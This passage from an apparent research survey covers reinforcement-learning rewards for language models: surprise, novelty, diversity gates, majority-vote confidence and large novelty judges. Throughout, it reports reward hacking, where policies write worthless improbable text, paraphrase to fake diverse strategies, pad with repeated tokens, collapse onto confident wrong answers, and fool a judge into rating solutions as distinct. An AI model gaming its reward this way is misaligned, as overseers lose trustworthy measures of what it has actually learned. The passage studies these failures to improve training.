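3. The total reward is r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B), where α scales the bonus and κ caps it at a fraction of the original reward.
4. The weight ω falls during training, so the model explores early and settles later.

The cap guards against the exploit of writing improbable but worthless text. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, for example, the reward for a correct answer can rise from 1 to at most 1.25, and the reward for a wrong one from −1 to at most −0.75. Nonsense therefore can't score higher than a correct answer, though an unusual mistake is still penalized less than a confident one. Dai and colleagues consider this difference useful because it discourages confident errors.

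A second bonus is for PPO, an older algorithm that also trains a network to estimate how much reward a partial solution will eventually earn. This network had up to 16 output heads, each trained on its own random share of the solutions, and the bonus was the standard deviation of their estimates, again with a cap. Like the disagreement rewards discussed earlier, the heads' disagreement shrank during training and was larger on problems unlike the training data, although it concerned future reward rather than the next observation.

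On four maths benchmarks, the surprise bonus raised the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 48.2% to 50.6%. This gain disappeared when the weight ω was held constant instead of being reduced, leaving the average at 48.2%. Using sixteen heads raised the PPO average from 46.5% to 48.6%.

The earlier formula for prediction error, entropy plus divergence, helps explain why a permanent bonus is a problem. When a model predicts its own samples, the divergence is zero at any model size. Only the entropy remains, so on average the bonus rewards the policy for being random.

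In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues argue that such a signal isn't curiosity in the original sense, because it measures only how varied the model's output is, not whether the model is getting better at predicting its environment. The objection is fair, but the checker does add outside information. When an improbable solution turns out to be correct, training makes the model more likely to produce it.

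*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) separates the two roles by measuring surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The divergence is then no longer zero, and the bonus also rewards the policy for moving away from its starting point. Because the copy is never updated, this reward doesn't fade with familiarity. The method therefore gives the bonus only for correct answers.

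### Paying only for correct answers

Suppose a model has to type one 8-bit symbol, like those on the four displays, and 16 of the 256 symbols are correct. If its only reward is surprisal, it does best by choosing evenly among all 256. It then earns 8 bits per attempt but is right only once in 16 attempts, and its output is noise that looks just like display C. If a gate limits the reward to correct symbols, the model does best by covering all 16 of them evenly. It then earns 4 bits per attempt and is always right.

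*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies this gate to whole solutions. A small separate network turns each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A correct solution gets a bonus of 1 minus its highest similarity to other solutions to the same problem, and a wrong one gets no bonus. *ExTra* adds the bonus after GRPO normalizes the rewards, so that it can't shrink the weight given to correctness.

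If every attempt at a problem is correct, the attempts all earn the same reward and GRPO alone provides no training signal, but the novelty bonus still does. If every attempt is wrong, the gate blocks the bonus, and ExTra restarts from a part of a failed attempt that the model wrote with low uncertainty.

The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The last column is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

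| Training | One attempt | Any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Restarts only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both, with a bonus five times larger | 41.6% | 60.9% |
| Both, with the policy's surprise as the novelty score | 49.4% | 67.9% |

Even with the gate, which gave wrong answers no bonus, a bonus five times the usual size made the model do worse than plain GRPO. Results from Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, suggest how this can happen. They gave a model a distillation bonus, which a small three-layer network calculated from the model's own internal features. Without a gate, training became unstable because the model could earn reward by writing "novel garbage". With a gate, a model trained at their usual bonus weight gave 12.6 different final answers per problem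 on a maths competition, and one trained at four times that weight gave 23.6. Each problem has only one right answer, so the extra variety was in the mistakes, and training for unusual correct solutions evidently encouraged unusual wrong ones too.

Even at its usual weight, the bonus slightly lowered maths accuracy, from 45.6% to 45.1% for Punjwani and Goldblum's smallest model, and general knowledge fell below its level before training. To address this, they train a separate explorer with the bonus, keep only its short, correct solutions, and use these to teach a student that never receives the bonus. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, one round of this raised the student's accuracy to 48.9%. The explorer may still exploit the novelty score, but the filtering keeps most of the resulting outputs out of the student's training data.

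Their setup may also allow another exploit, which they don't test for. The novelty score depends on internal features that change as the policy trains, so familiar solutions could start to look new, as familiar places did for the Dreamer agent.

A gate also doesn't prevent worthless variety among correct solutions. A model can reword a proof, rearrange its equations or add an irrelevant remark without changing the answer, so the number of different correct texts is practically unlimited. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) introduced DIVER, a method that caps its diversity bonus and gives it only for correct solutions, because on hard problems diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), by Lee, Kim and colleagues, examined models trained this way. With nonsense excluded by the gate, the exploit had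 shifted to paraphrase. The models' solutions kept their variety of wording or equations but used fewer distinct approaches than before training, and late in training 80.6% of the gain in textual variety came from solutions that shared an approach.

No program can check whether a piece of creative writing is correct, so *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a quality score as the gate, with penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting. A policy may also learn to exploit the quality score, which would make the gate less reliable.

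### Paying for confidence instead of surprise

Other researchers reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with itself, which is the opposite of a curiosity signal. Given the four displays, an agent rewarded this way would choose A and stay there. These rewards are attractive because they can be computed without known correct answers. In majority voting, for example, the model answers a question many times, and every attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1.

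He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why this mainly strengthens what the model already believes. If each round of training fully optimised the reward, the majority answer would change as follows:

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy near its previous version. If the multiplier is 2, a majority answer with a probability of 60% rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real updates move only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct.

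In one set of experiments, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. The experiments tested five rewards of this kind with many training settings. Nearly all eventually got worse, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding raw probability led to very short answers, while rewarding low entropy led models to pad their text with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict.

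Training on single problems showed the same tendency. In 22 of 25 cases, it only made the model more confident in the answer it initially preferred, whether or not that answer was correct. Training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems but has little effect on others.

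Across seven models, the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate ranged from 34 to 383. A better starting model delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. The length of the delay depended mostly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. Size alone didn't determine how long a model lasted, since a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters lasted 280 steps and a Llama model with 8 billion lasted 40.

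Surprise would not necessarily be a better reward on its own. Dai and colleagues always combine it with a checker, while He and colleagues' confidence rewards work without one. In the example with 256 symbols, a model rewarded only for surprise would eventually type random symbols, and one rewarded only for confidence would type the same symbol every time, perhaps a wrong one.

### Judges larger than the policy

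Two studies from 2026 use a novelty scorer much larger than the policy. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters using judges with 32 or 72 billion. The judge groups eight attempts at a problem by overall strategy, ignoring differences in wording. Training then reduces the weight of attempts that share a strategy, so a correct solution that uses a rare strategy counts for more.

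With the largest judge, the success rate on hard competition problems, averaged over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts, was 0.160, compared with 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning. People also counted how many known solution methods the model found on 20 problems. It found more than it had before any reinforcement learning on four problems and the same number on the other 16, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the novelty reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

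Lee and colleagues tested a similar reward on a policy with 3 billion parameters. The judge that supplied the reward had 35 billion, though it uses only about 3 billion for each token. They also evaluated the solutions with a second judge, GPT-5.2, which played no part in training and had agreed with human labels in 85% of cases. The table shows how many distinct approaches each judge found in 16 correct solutions.

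| Policy | Judge used for the reward | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Reward for rare approaches | 1.66 | 1.43 |

Variety fell by 18% from its starting level when measured by the judge that supplied the reward, but by 38% when measured by the independent judge, which found less variety than after ordinary training. Two other versions of the reward gave similar results. The policy had learned to write solutions that the judge supplying the reward rated as different, without using more approaches.

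Its accuracy still improved slightly, both on single attempts and when it had 32. A model can therefore succeed more often over many attempts even as its range of strategies narrows, and a higher success rate over many attempts is the main evidence in Hu, Wang and colleagues' study. Their larger judges may have been harder to exploit, but the researchers measured the result with an independent judge on only those 20 problems.

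Unlike the predictors in earlier sections, these judges also classify finished solutions rather than forecast, and they don't learn during training, so the policy can keep exploiting the same mistake. Unlike the reward-model experiments, neither study trained the same policy against judges of several sizes. Lee and colleagues showed that a policy can exploit a judge with more than ten times as many parameters, but not whether a larger judge would have made the exploit harder to find. The novelty predictors used by Dai and colleagues and by Punjwani and Goldblum do learn during training, but they are the policy itself or small networks attached to it, so those studies can't show what happens when a learning predictor outgrows its policy.
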